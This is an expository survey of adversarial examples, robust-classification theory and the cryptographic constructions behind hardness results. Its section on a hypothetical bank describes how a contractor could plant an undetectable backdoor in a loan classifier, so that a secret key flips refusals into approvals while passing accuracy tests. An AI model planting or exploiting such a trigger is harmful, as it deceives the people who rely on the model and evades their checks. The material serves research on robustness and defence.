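# Computational Hardness, Adversarial Examples and the Limits of Certifying Robustness

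## Adversarial examples and the idea of computational hardness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The models are mostly classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the object in a photograph or a yes or no on a loan application. A problem is computationally hard when no procedure solves it in a reasonable time, even if a solution exists. Computational hardness bears on whether anyone can train a model that resists adversarial examples, and on whether someone who receives a finished model can check that it does.

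Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, and shifted every pixel of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts, though a person sees no difference. The method takes little computation because one pass through the network shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the network's error. The attacker then shifts each pixel in that direction.

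One explanation for adversarial examples is that small changes add up. Suppose a model scores an input by a weighted sum of n numbers, with weights of average size m. Moving each number by ε in the worse direction shifts the score by εmn. The change to each number stays at ε, but the effect on the score grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers.

This weakness arises without anyone planting it, and years of defensive work have reduced but not removed it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered test images, but 75.28% when a standard set of attacks can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the models score between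 26% and 64% under attack with a limit of 4/255.

### A bank buys a loan classifier

Someone could also plant a backdoor in a classifier deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank can easily check accuracy by running the classifier on labelled applications it has held back and counting the errors. But a random sample reveals very little about how the classifier handles inputs that almost never occur by chance, and an attacker can choose to submit those inputs.

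So Snoogle could build a backdoor into the classifier. Anyone with the secret backdoor key could change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it, perhaps by altering only the last digits of the amount. For example, an applicant who would be refused 20,000 might be approved for 20,013. Snoogle could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would have refused. The accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor, because honest applicants hardly ever enter the right digits by chance.

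### What counts as robust

What the bank wants can be written as a formula. Let D be the distribution of applications X with their correct labels Y, let h be the classifier, and fix a way of measuring distance and a perturbation radius ε, the largest change under consideration. The robust loss is the probability that some change within the radius causes an error:

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\Pr_{(X,Y)\sim D}\big[\text{some }\Delta\text{ with }\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon\text{ gives }h(X+\Delta)\neq Y\big]$$

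At ε = 0, the robust loss is the ordinary error rate. A classifier is robust if its robust loss is small; *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) sets the threshold at 1%. The distance can be defined in different ways. For images it is often the largest change to any single pixel, and for bit strings it is often the number of flipped bits.

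The word "some" means the formula concerns the worst change for each input, and random changes are a poor substitute for it. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on inputs with random noise, it still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial examples instead reduced that share from 89.4% to 17.9%. A bank that changes applications at random and sees steady decisions has therefore learned little about how its model handles the worst changes. The leaderboard figures can also overstate robustness, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. They can't understate it, because every adversarial example an attack finds is real.

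Papers also differ, often without saying so, in which label they compare with the classifier's answer on the changed input. The formula uses the true label of the original input, so an error means h(x′) ≠ c(x), where x is the original input, x′ is the changed input and c gives the true label. Other work uses the true label of the changed input, so an error means h(x′) ≠ c(x′). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that the two definitions agree whenever no change within the radius alters the true label. This condition is plausible for the panda but does not hold in general.

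*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the true label records whether a fixed set of positions in a bit string contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any one of those bits flips the true label, so a classifier that computes the rule perfectly has a robust loss of 1, the worst possible, under the original-label definition and 0 under the true-label definition. The bank has the same problem if its own policy is to refuse everything above 50,000. A correct classifier should change its answer between 50,000 and 50,001, but the original-label definition counts that change as a failure.

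The disagreement can also make a model look better than it is. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and robust models still classified it as a 3. They also tested a model that was guaranteed, for 87% of test digits, to keep its correct classification under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The guarantee was sound, but on images they altered by hand within that limit, the model agreed with human labellers 12% of the time. Much of the fault lies with the choice of limit, since 0.4 is two fifths of the way from black to white.

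Robustness near the test images also does not imply that a model will classify more distant images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance level, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time. These images were designed to be hard for the models used to generate them. However, 17 other robust models tested on the same images also agreed with people only 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

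Most work still uses the original label because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, changed inputs usually have no labels to compare with. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the true label on principle. Using the original label does little harm when the classes are so far apart that no permitted change can move an input from one to another, and a theorist can ensure this when designing the classification task.

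### Learning, attacking, certifying

The question "Is robustness hard?" conflates three tasks. The first is learning a robust model from data. The second is attacking a given model, which means finding an adversarial example for a given input. The third is certifying a given model. A certificate is a checkable proof that the model has no adversarial example within a stated radius of a stated input, and a certifier is a procedure that examines a model and either accepts it as robust or declines to. In the loan story, an honest trainer would face the learning task, a dishonest customer would face the attack task, and the bank would face the certification task.

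Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, separate the tasks by their logical form:

- Attack: *there is* a change within the radius that alters the output.
- Certification: *for every* change within the radius, the output stays the same.
- Learning: *there are* weights such that, *for every* change within the radius, the output stays the same.

An attacker needs to find only one change to the input that causes a misclassification, and may find it by luck. A certifier has to show that no allowed change causes one, and a failed attack shows this only for the changes it tried. A learner has to search for weights that make the classifier robust, even though robustness is itself laborious to check, and can succeed only if a robust classifier exists.

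For very simple models, attack and certification are both easy. Take a classifier that answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x + b. If each coordinate may move by at most ε, the most damaging change moves every coordinate against the correct answer y, and it lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This gives both the best attack and a certificate, since the input is safe whenever the margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁. A model that is easy to check can still be fragile. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under this attack with ε = 0.25. Deep networks have no such simple formula, and for them the three tasks can differ in difficulty. Diochnos and colleagues stress that even when an adversarial example exists, finding it may be infeasible.

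### What "infeasible" means

Theorists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem size n. Degwekar and colleagues warn that this convention is coarse, since a running time of n⁵⁰ counts as efficient but is useless in practice. But it gives theorists a stable definition to use in proofs. A quantity is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p.

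Now suppose that an examiner receives one sample, either from source P or from source Q, and answers 0 or 1. In the bank's case the sample would be a classifier, from honest training or from Snoogle's tampered version. The distinguishing advantage of a test A is

$$\big|\Pr_{Z\sim P}[A(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q}[A(Z)=1]\big|$$

The advantage ranges from 0, for a test that does no better than guessing, to 1, for a test that is always right. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has negligible advantage. They are statistically close if every test has a small advantage, however much computation it uses.

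The gap between these two notions can be very large. A pseudorandom generator stretches n random bits into 2n bits that look random. It has at most 2ⁿ outputs among 2²ⁿ possible strings, so a truly random string is almost never one of them. An examiner with unlimited time can list every output, check whether the sample is on the list, and nearly always tell correctly whether it came from the generator. For n = 200, the list has more entries than the Earth has atoms. If the generator is secure, no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

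Cryptography must rely on limits to an attacker's computing power. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that no scheme that encrypts a long message under a much shorter key can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power. Such encryption is possible against bounded attackers, but it requires problems that are hard on randomly drawn instances. NP-hardness, the best-known kind of hardness, doesn't guarantee this because it concerns a problem's worst instances, and the instances that people meet may be far easier.

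### The building blocks

The results on robustness use five tools from cryptography and coding theory. Error-correcting codes work unconditionally, but the other four tools rest on unproved assumptions, some of which now look more secure than others. Proving that one-way functions exist would settle the P versus NP problem.

**One-way functions** are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Degwekar and colleagues describe the requirement as the ability to generate hard problems together with their solutions. The existence of one-way functions is the minimal assumption in cryptography, and pseudorandom functions and digital signatures both follow from it.

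**Pseudorandom functions** are families of functions in which a short key determines each function. Without the key, no efficient procedure that queries the function can distinguish it from one whose values were chosen by coin toss. A learner therefore can't predict the value at a new input better than by guessing, even with as much data as it can feasibly collect and process. Anyone who has the key can compute the value quickly.

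A **digital signature** scheme consists of three procedures. *Gen* produces a secret signing key and a public verification key. *Sign* uses the secret key to attach a signature to a message. *Verify* uses the public key to accept or reject a message and its signature, so anyone can easily check whether a signature is valid. In a secure scheme, nobody without the secret key can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice.

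**Error-correcting codes** add redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after damage. If each bit is repeated three times, the decoder can correct one flip in each triple. Good codes allow efficient recovery even after an adversary has corrupted a constant fraction of the bits. In one construction that Degwekar and colleagues use, that fraction is just under a quarter. An adversarial perturbation of bounded size is this kind of damage.

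The more specific assumptions concern noisy linear equations. In learning parity with noise, there is a secret string s of n bits. Each sample consists of n random bits a and the parity of the number of positions where a and s are both 1, flipped with probability r. Without noise, school algebra recovers s from roughly n samples. But the algebra works by adding equations together, which compounds the errors when there is noise, and experts believe that no efficient method can even tell the noisy samples from random bits. If the problem is hard at a constant noise rate such as 0.1, it yields one-way functions and secret-key encryption but not much more. Hardness at a rate of about 1/√n also yields public-key encryption.

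Learning with errors replaces parities with sums modulo a larger number q, and rare flips with small errors. Oded Regev introduced it in 2005 and showed that an efficient solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating quantities such as the length of the shortest vector in *any* lattice (a regular grid of points in n dimensions). His paper, *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, also shows that a distinguisher which works for a non-negligible fraction of secrets yields one that works for all of them, so the hard secrets are not rare.

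The continuous version comes from Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, and suits machine learning better because it deals in real numbers. A sample is a pair (y, z), where y is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers and

$$z=\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1$$

Here s is a secret direction, ⟨y, s⟩ is the component of y along it, γ is a scale factor of order √d or more, and e is a small Gaussian error. The task is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which z is uniform on [0, 1) and independent of y. Anyone who knows s can do this by checking whether z is close to the fractional part of γ⟨y, s⟩. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) proved in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* that without s, the problem is at least as hard as ordinary learning with errors, for suitable parameters.

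## Robust classifiers that exist but cannot be learned efficiently

By 2018, attackers had broken most methods for making large image classifiers robust, and nobody could say whether the fault lay with the methods or with the problem. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set out four possible explanations. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, then noticed a missing case, and Degwekar and colleagues describe all five as "worlds" in which a given task may lie:

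- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but every such classifier takes too long to run.
- A fast robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much data.
- A modest amount of data is enough to identify a fast robust classifier, but the computation is infeasible.
- Efficient robust learning is possible, and we have yet to find the right algorithm.

There is some evidence that robust classifiers might not exist. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi modelled an image as g(r), where r is a list of d random Gaussian numbers and g is a smooth function. The vector r has length about √d, but in high dimensions a step of constant length takes most points across the boundary of any region of substantial probability, so no classifier can resist such steps. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L, such a step changes the image by at most about L. Bubeck and colleagues reply in their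 earlier paper that people seem to be robust classifiers with a low error rate, which suggests that for real images L is too large for the argument to be very informative.

A failure of neural networks is even weaker evidence. Gilmer and co-authors trained networks to tell points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere with the same centre, and found adversarial examples near most points, even though a classifier that measures the distance from the centre solves the task robustly.

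### Why data is rarely the obstacle

Learning theorists count training examples and running time separately. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) traces this practice to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. Robust learning needs surprisingly few examples.

Suppose a trainer has a list of N candidate classifiers, and one of them makes no robust errors. The trainer draws n labelled examples and strikes out every candidate that some permitted change to one of those examples would fool. The good candidate always survives. A candidate whose robust loss exceeds η survives a single random example with probability below 1 − η, and survives all n with probability below (1 − η)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ηn). Adding up over the list, the chance that any bad candidate survives is at most N·e^(−ηn). This is below β as soon as

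$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\beta)}{\eta}$$

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of N. If N = 2ᵈ with d = 1,000, and η and β are both 1%, then ln N is about 693, and about 69,800 examples are enough to choose among about 10³⁰¹ candidates. Doubling d to 2,000 squares the number of candidates but raises the number of examples only to about 139,100.

Bubeck and colleagues prove a more general version in which even the best candidate has some robust loss δ. To get within δ′ of δ, the trainer needs on the order of (δ + δ′)/δ′² · log N examples. Neither version gives a usable training method, because the trainer would have to decide, for each of the 10³⁰¹ candidates, whether any permitted change to any training input causes an error.

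Schmidt and co-authors provided the main evidence on the other side. Their task has two Gaussian clouds of points in d dimensions, with centres about √d apart. One labelled example is enough for ordinary learning, but a classifier that withstands a constant change to every coordinate needs on the order of √d examples. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. The increase is therefore polynomial. The hard case is a family of about 2ᵈ possible tasks, so by the counting argument, on the order of d examples always suffice.

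Real models have continuous weights, which makes the list of candidates infinite. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn handled this by covering the possible data distributions with a finite grid. If neural networks with m weights in ℓ layers can approximately generate the data, the logarithm of the grid's size grows roughly in proportion to mℓ.

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved that a class of VC dimension v needs on the order of (v + log(1/β))/η examples for robust learning when the class contains a perfect robust classifier. Ordinary learning needs the same number, up to a constant factor. The result holds for any set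 of permitted changes, and the best previous bound could be exponential in v.

Both proofs train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri explain why this works with a short counting argument. If the vote of the classifiers trained without an example (x, y) is wrong at some point z near x, then at least half of those classifiers are wrong at z. Every classifier trained with the example is right at z, because its training ruled out errors near x. Any classifier that is wrong at z must therefore have been trained without the example. A class of VC dimension v can produce only a limited number of error patterns, so at most 60v training examples can go wrong in this way, however large the data set is.

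These bounds are compatible with the result for the two Gaussian clouds because they concern the worst distribution of data, and ordinary learning on the clouds needs far fewer examples than in its worst case. The bounds are also compatible with the common finding that networks trained on adversarial examples do far better on their training data than on new data, since the voting method assumes that each training run is carried out perfectly.

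The difficulty now lies in that assumption. Each run has to find the classifier with the fewest robust errors on a given sample. Montasser shows that if this step is efficient for some class and some set of changes, then robust learning is efficient too, at least when a perfect robust classifier exists. The number of runs depends on the dual VC dimension, which equals v for linear classifiers but is as large as 2^(v+1) − 1 for some classes. Montasser also proves that a learner who uses this step as a black box can't in general succeed with fewer runs, even with unlimited data.

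### Learning from averages

It is very hard to prove outright that no efficient algorithm exists for a task, so theorists usually either assume that some well-studied problem is hard or restrict the algorithms they consider. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn restricted the algorithms to those in the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced.

In this model the learner chooses a function h with values between 0 and 1 and receives the average of h over each class, with an error of up to τ, but never sees individual examples. Many machine learning methods can work this way. Gradient descent, for instance, only needs the average gradient of the loss over the data. An average over n random examples is typically off by about 1/√n, so it takes about 1/τ² examples to estimate an average with precision τ.

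The hard task depends on pairs of distributions that have the same simple averages but are easy to tell apart when seen directly. For example, distribution A takes the values −1 and +1 with probability 1/2 each, while distribution B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 and +√3 with probability 1/6 each. Under both, the averages of x, x² and x³ are 0, 1 and 0, the same as for a standard Gaussian. They first differ in the average of x⁴, which is 1 under A and 3 under B. Yet a single draw is enough to tell which distribution it came from, even after a shift of 0.36, because the values of A and B are always at least 0.73 apart.

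Bubeck and colleagues use more points, placed at the roots of two successive Hermite polynomials. This matches the first m moments (averages of powers of x) of the Gaussian while keeping the two sets of values about 1/√m apart. They also blur each point slightly to give the distributions smooth densities.

The full task puts this difference into a secret k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. Along each of the k axes, inputs of class 0 follow A and inputs of class 1 follow B. In every other direction, both classes are Gaussian noise. Someone who knows the subspace can classify an input by projecting it onto the subspace and checking whether most of the k coordinates lie near A's values or B's. The k small gaps combine into a distance of order √(k/m), so this classifier is robust.

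A learner who does not know the subspace has to find it through queries. Querying the average of a polynomial of degree up to m does not help, because the answer is exactly what it would be for pure noise. A more complex query can detect one particular subspace, but there are exponentially many nearly orthogonal subspaces, and a query that detects one gives almost no information about the others. The learner therefore needs a number of queries that is exponential in a power of d.

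The task described so far is hard even without an attacker. Appending one more coordinate, which is 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1, makes ordinary learning trivial, because a linear classifier can read the class off that coordinate. But an attacker who can move inputs by slightly more than ρ can erase this difference, and then only the secret subspace distinguishes the classes.

The lower bound holds even if every answer the learner receives has a precision τ that is exponentially small in a power of d. Getting answers with precision 2⁻⁵⁰ from data would take about 2¹⁰⁰ examples, or 10³⁰. However, the robustness in this task is modest. The classifier that uses the subspace withstands changes of constant size, or at best a little under √(log d), while the inputs have length about √d. For d = 1,000,000, √(log d) is about 3.7 and √d is 1,000.

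The model also leaves out every method that works with individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. Bubeck and colleagues expect nearest-neighbour classification to fail because the distances from an input to the training examples have almost the same distribution for both classes, but they have not proved this.

They also argued that an efficient way around the bound would be a remarkable breakthrough, because the only known problems that were exponentially hard for statistical queries but easy in general involved linear equations over finite fields. That argument is weaker now, because Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, solved a close relative of the task, with real numbers and a single hidden direction s.

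In the simplest version of the task, the component ⟨x, s⟩ of every input along s is a whole number. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, which the learner can compute. The same relation holds among the d + 1 unknown whole numbers. The learner can recover these numbers with lattice basis reduction, a standard method for finding short vectors in a lattice, and then solve linear equations for s. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) later showed that matching moments is enough to make such cases hard for statistical query algorithms too. Lattice methods therefore outperform every efficient statistical query algorithm on them.

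This attack does not break the original task. The lattice method works only if the components lie exponentially close to their exact values, whereas Bubeck and colleagues blur theirs by about 1/m. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) likewise notes that its similar algorithm does not get past the known lower bounds when the blur is non-negligible. Still, the attack is a reason to be cautious about statistical query bounds, which are good evidence about gradient-based training but weaker evidence about algorithms in general.

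### A generator with a trapdoor

The second 2018 paper, by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, covers every efficient algorithm but relies on an unproved assumption. It uses a pseudorandom generator that stretches n/2 random bits to n bits. Class 0 consists of truly random n-bit strings, and class 1 consists of the generator's outputs. The outputs are so rare among all strings that a random string almost certainly differs from every output in a constant fraction of its bits. A classifier that searches for the nearest output is therefore very robust, but the search takes exponential time. No efficient classifier can beat guessing, even on unaltered inputs, because that would break the generator.

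The construction uses a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognise, so that an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to find. The generator is Blum–Blum–Shub, which works with squares modulo N = pq, where p and q are large primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4. In the version that Degwekar and colleagues analyse, it repeatedly squares a starting number modulo N, outputs one bit of each result, such as whether it is odd, and then outputs the last number in full.

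In a toy case, p = 7, q = 11 and N = 77. Starting from 4, repeated squaring modulo 77 gives 16, 25, 9 and 4. The output is the parities of the first three results (0 for even, 1 for odd), which are 0, 1, 1, followed by the last result, 4. Someone who knows the factors of 77 can work backwards. Modulo 77, the number 4 has four square roots (2, 9, 68 and 75), and only 9 is itself a square. The same step leads from 9 to 25 and then to 16. The parities of these numbers match the bits in the output, so the string came from the generator. A random string with many bits would almost never pass this test. For large N, nobody knows an efficient way to take these roots without the factors, and the outputs look random under the standard assumption that squares modulo N are hard to recognise.

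So anyone who knows p and q can classify quickly. On the order of n examples carry enough information to determine the secret, but no efficient learner can recover it from them. As in the earlier task, an added coordinate gives away the label, which makes ordinary learning easy. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) later presented the two tasks together.

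Bubeck, Lee and colleagues also stated that the fast classifier is as robust as the slow one, which Degwekar and colleagues dispute. The backward calculation starts from the last number, and a single wrong bit there spoils every step that follows. The classifier can try to correct the errors by testing all strings that differ from the input in one bit, then in two, and so on. A string of 10,000 bits requires 10,000 tests for one flip, about 50 million for two, about 8 × 10¹⁷ for five and about 3 × 10³³ for ten. The running time stays polynomial only if the number of flips is a fixed constant. Whether the factors of N help against more flips than that appears to be an open question in computational number theory.

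### A secret function inside an error-correcting code

Degwekar and colleagues use an error-correcting code to avoid this problem. They also need a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist. They prove a converse as well, showing that this kind of hardness can't arise without one-way functions.

The construction uses a pseudorandom function F with a secret key, which maps a string x to a single bit. Each input starts from a random x. The message is (x, F(x)) for class 0 and (x, 1 − F(x)) for class 1. A code that can correct m/8 errors encodes this message as m bits, and the class label is then added in front as an extra bit.

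A miniature version shows how the parts interact. Let x have two bits, and let F(00) = 1, F(01) = 0, F(10) = 0 and F(11) = 1. The code repeats each bit of the message three times. For x = 10 the two classes look like this:

| Class | Message | Full input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 111 000 000 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 111 000 111 |

An ordinary learner soon finds that the first bit always equals the label, and the resulting classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs. But an attacker can fool it by changing one bit, turning 1 111 000 111 into 0 111 000 111. A classifier with access to F ignores the first bit and decodes the rest to the message 1, 0, 1. It looks up F(10) = 0 and correctly answers 1 because the last bit of the message differs from that value. If the attacker flips one of the other nine bits instead, a majority vote within each triple corrects the error.

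The miniature is easy to learn robustly, though, because each labelled training example shows the value of F at one x, and x has only four possible values. A 128-bit x has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A million examples would cover about one part in 10³² of them, so a new input almost never contains an x that the learner has seen before. Since F is pseudorandom, an efficient learner can't predict its value at an unseen x, and can only guess once the attacker has set the first bit to 0.

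The obstacle is computation, not data. If the key also has 128 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ candidate classifiers, and by the formula above about 9,300 examples are enough to pick one with a robust loss of at most 1%. But a computer that tested 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

The attack is trivial to carry out and does not require looking at the classifier. It brings the accuracy of every efficiently learned classifier to within a negligible margin of chance, while the classifier with the key withstands changes to an eighth of the bits. The hardness result holds whether the learner outputs a neural network, a decision tree or some other program. Servedio calls such results representation-independent and credits Kearns and Valiant with the first ones. Kearns and Valiant had already shown that pseudorandom functions are hard to learn. The new construction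 builds a learning task from such a function so that ordinary learning is easy and a robust classifier exists.

One can object that the attacker contributes rather little to the hardness. The core of the task is a function that nobody can learn efficiently, and the ordinary task is easy only because the label bit reveals the answer. Degwekar and colleagues also say that the hardness comes from the function, not the perturbations.

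### Noisy codewords

Their other main construction does better on this point. It has no label bit, and the task is easy until someone adds noise.

A linear code is the set of bit strings that pass certain parity checks, each of which requires an even number of ones among chosen positions. Class 0 consists of the strings in such a code, with 8n bits each, and class 1 consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. Given enough examples, a learner can work out the code with school algebra and then classify unaltered inputs. It can also generate new inputs of either class, which is infeasible in the task with the secret function.

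The attacker flips a few bits at random. The parity checks that the learner can find with algebra typically involve about half of all positions. After these flips, such a check is about as likely to come out odd as even, so it no longer indicates the class. To tell the classes apart, the learner would have to solve the problem of learning parity with noise.

However, the task's designer can plant n secret sparse checks in the code, each on t positions, where t is odd and about √n/3. The designer disguises them by adding random combinations of dense checks. If learning parity with noise is hard at a noise rate of about 1/√n, no efficient procedure can tell the disguised list of checks from a random one.

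An unaltered string of class 0 passes all the sparse checks, and one of class 1 fails them all, because flipping an odd number of bits changes the parity. Each position appears in at most t of the sparse checks, except with negligible probability. So each flip by the attacker changes at most t results. Take n = 3,600, which gives t = 19 and strings of 28,800 bits, and let the attacker make up to 60 flips. These change at most 60 × 19 = 1,140 results. A string of class 0 then fails at most 1,140 of the 3,600 checks, and a string of class 1 fails at least 2,460. A classifier that knows the sparse checks can count the failures and compare the total with 1,800. (The numbers only illustrate the counting, and a secure version would need a larger n.)

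The hardness in this task does come from the perturbation, but the construction needs a stronger assumption, that parity with noise is hard at a noise rate low enough for public-key encryption. The efficient classifier is also much less robust than in the previous construction, tolerating about √n flips among 8n bits instead of a constant fraction. Degwekar and colleagues give a parallel construction from learning with errors, in which the attacker slightly shifts numbers modulo q.

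### When no fast robust classifier exists

In the tasks with a trapdoor or key, a trainer with enormous computing power could find the secret once and then deploy a fast robust classifier. In other tasks this would not help, because every robust classifier is slow to run. The plain generator gave one example, but even ordinary classification was infeasible in that case.

Degwekar and colleagues get a cleaner example by replacing the pseudorandom function F with a function g that no efficient program can predict noticeably better than guessing. The label bit again makes ordinary classification trivial. Once the attacker erases it, a classifier has to compute g(x), which is possible in principle but takes too long.

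This example needs no cryptographic assumption, because a counting argument shows that such functions exist. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions from n bits to one bit, but only about 2ˢ programs of s bits. For n = 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so programs of up to a trillion bits can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions. These programs almost certainly can't compute a randomly chosen g, and a similar count shows that they can't even approximate it.

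A drawback is that producing the inputs also requires computing g. A stronger assumption removes this problem. The construction then uses a one-way function f that maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings, together with a bit b(z) that is infeasible to predict from f(z). To make an input, the sampler draws z first and then computes f(z) and b(z), both of which are easy. The classifier sees only f(z) and would have to recover b(z) from it.

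Noisy codewords give a further example if the attacker can flip about a tenth of the bits. For a random code that encodes n bits as 8n, a slow classifier can still find the nearest codeword. The hardness result depends on the assumption that at this noise level no short secret helps, even one computed from the code with unlimited time. Any efficient robust classifier would be such a secret, so under this assumption none exists.

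### Data for which robustness costs little extra

All these tasks use specially designed data, and for some simpler kinds of data the gap between ordinary and robust learning nearly disappears. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) studies inputs that follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. It considers all classifiers for which a random input lies within distance r of the decision boundary with probability at most Kr, for every r. Any such classifier is robust on most inputs when r is small. K is a constant for balls and at most of order d^(1/4) for general convex sets.

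An older method fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies by its sign. This is nearly as accurate as the best classifier of this kind, but it can be fragile because the polynomial may change sign in many places. One remedy is to penalise the polynomial for varying within distance r of the training inputs, but this requires finding its largest and smallest values in a ball, which is NP-hard in general.

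Lange and colleagues get around this by giving the polynomial an extra variable a for the size of the permitted change. They require the polynomial Q(x, a) to rise at least as fast in a as it changes in any direction of x, apart from a small average violation. After some smoothing, Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) are upper and lower bounds on the polynomial's values within distance r of x. The requirement is convex, so an optimiser can handle it efficiently without searching for the worst change.

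The resulting classifier has an error rate within ε of the best in the class, and a random input lies within distance r of its boundary with probability of order Kr. If Kr is no larger than about ε, the running time is d to the power K²/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This matches what is known for ordinary learning of the same classes, which is already slow. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100. The theorem depends on the Gaussian assumption, which the hidden-subspace task satisfies only in its low moments and the codeword tasks do not satisfy at all.

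## Whether hardness explains the fragility of real models

Theorists designed every hard-to-learn task described so far. To explain the fragility of real image classifiers in the same way, one has to make four claims about photographs:

1. A robust classifier exists, because people recognise objects robustly.
2. A feasible amount of data is enough to identify one.
3. Efficient training methods nevertheless fail to find one.
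4. The obstacle must therefore be computation.

Nobody disputes that training falls short of full robustness. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image models, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 0% of test images correctly under attack, and the best model classifies 73.71% correctly. The other claims are less certain.

### How robust people are

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the model that scores 73.71%. They then examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that it got wrong under attack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. Assuming they would have correctly classified every image that the model got right, they would have scored 90.46% overall.

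Some of the errors come from flaws in the benchmark. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer showed the labelled object clearly. On 39% of these, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the 727 images, the model scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%.

These figures may overstate human robustness, because the attacks targeted the network. Nobody can compute, pixel by pixel, which change would most confuse a person, so human robustness in the worst case is unknown. The study supports the existence of a classifier that is right on perhaps 90% to 96% of images, which is less than the 99% in the formal definition. That is well above what training achieves, so there is a gap to explain, but it is smaller than the gap between 74% and 100%.

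### When data is the obstacle

The counting argument that a small amount of data is enough assumes that a changed input keeps the label of the original. If errors are instead judged by the true label of the changed input, far more data can be needed.

Gourdeau and colleagues give an example with bit strings. Suppose the label is either the first bit or the second bit, and these two bits always agree in the data. No number of examples will show which rule is correct, but an attacker who flips the first bit makes the rules disagree, so any answer is wrong under one of them. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this to every nontrivial class of rules. If the data can follow any distribution, a polynomial number of examples is not enough for robust learning against a single flipped bit, even with unlimited computing power.

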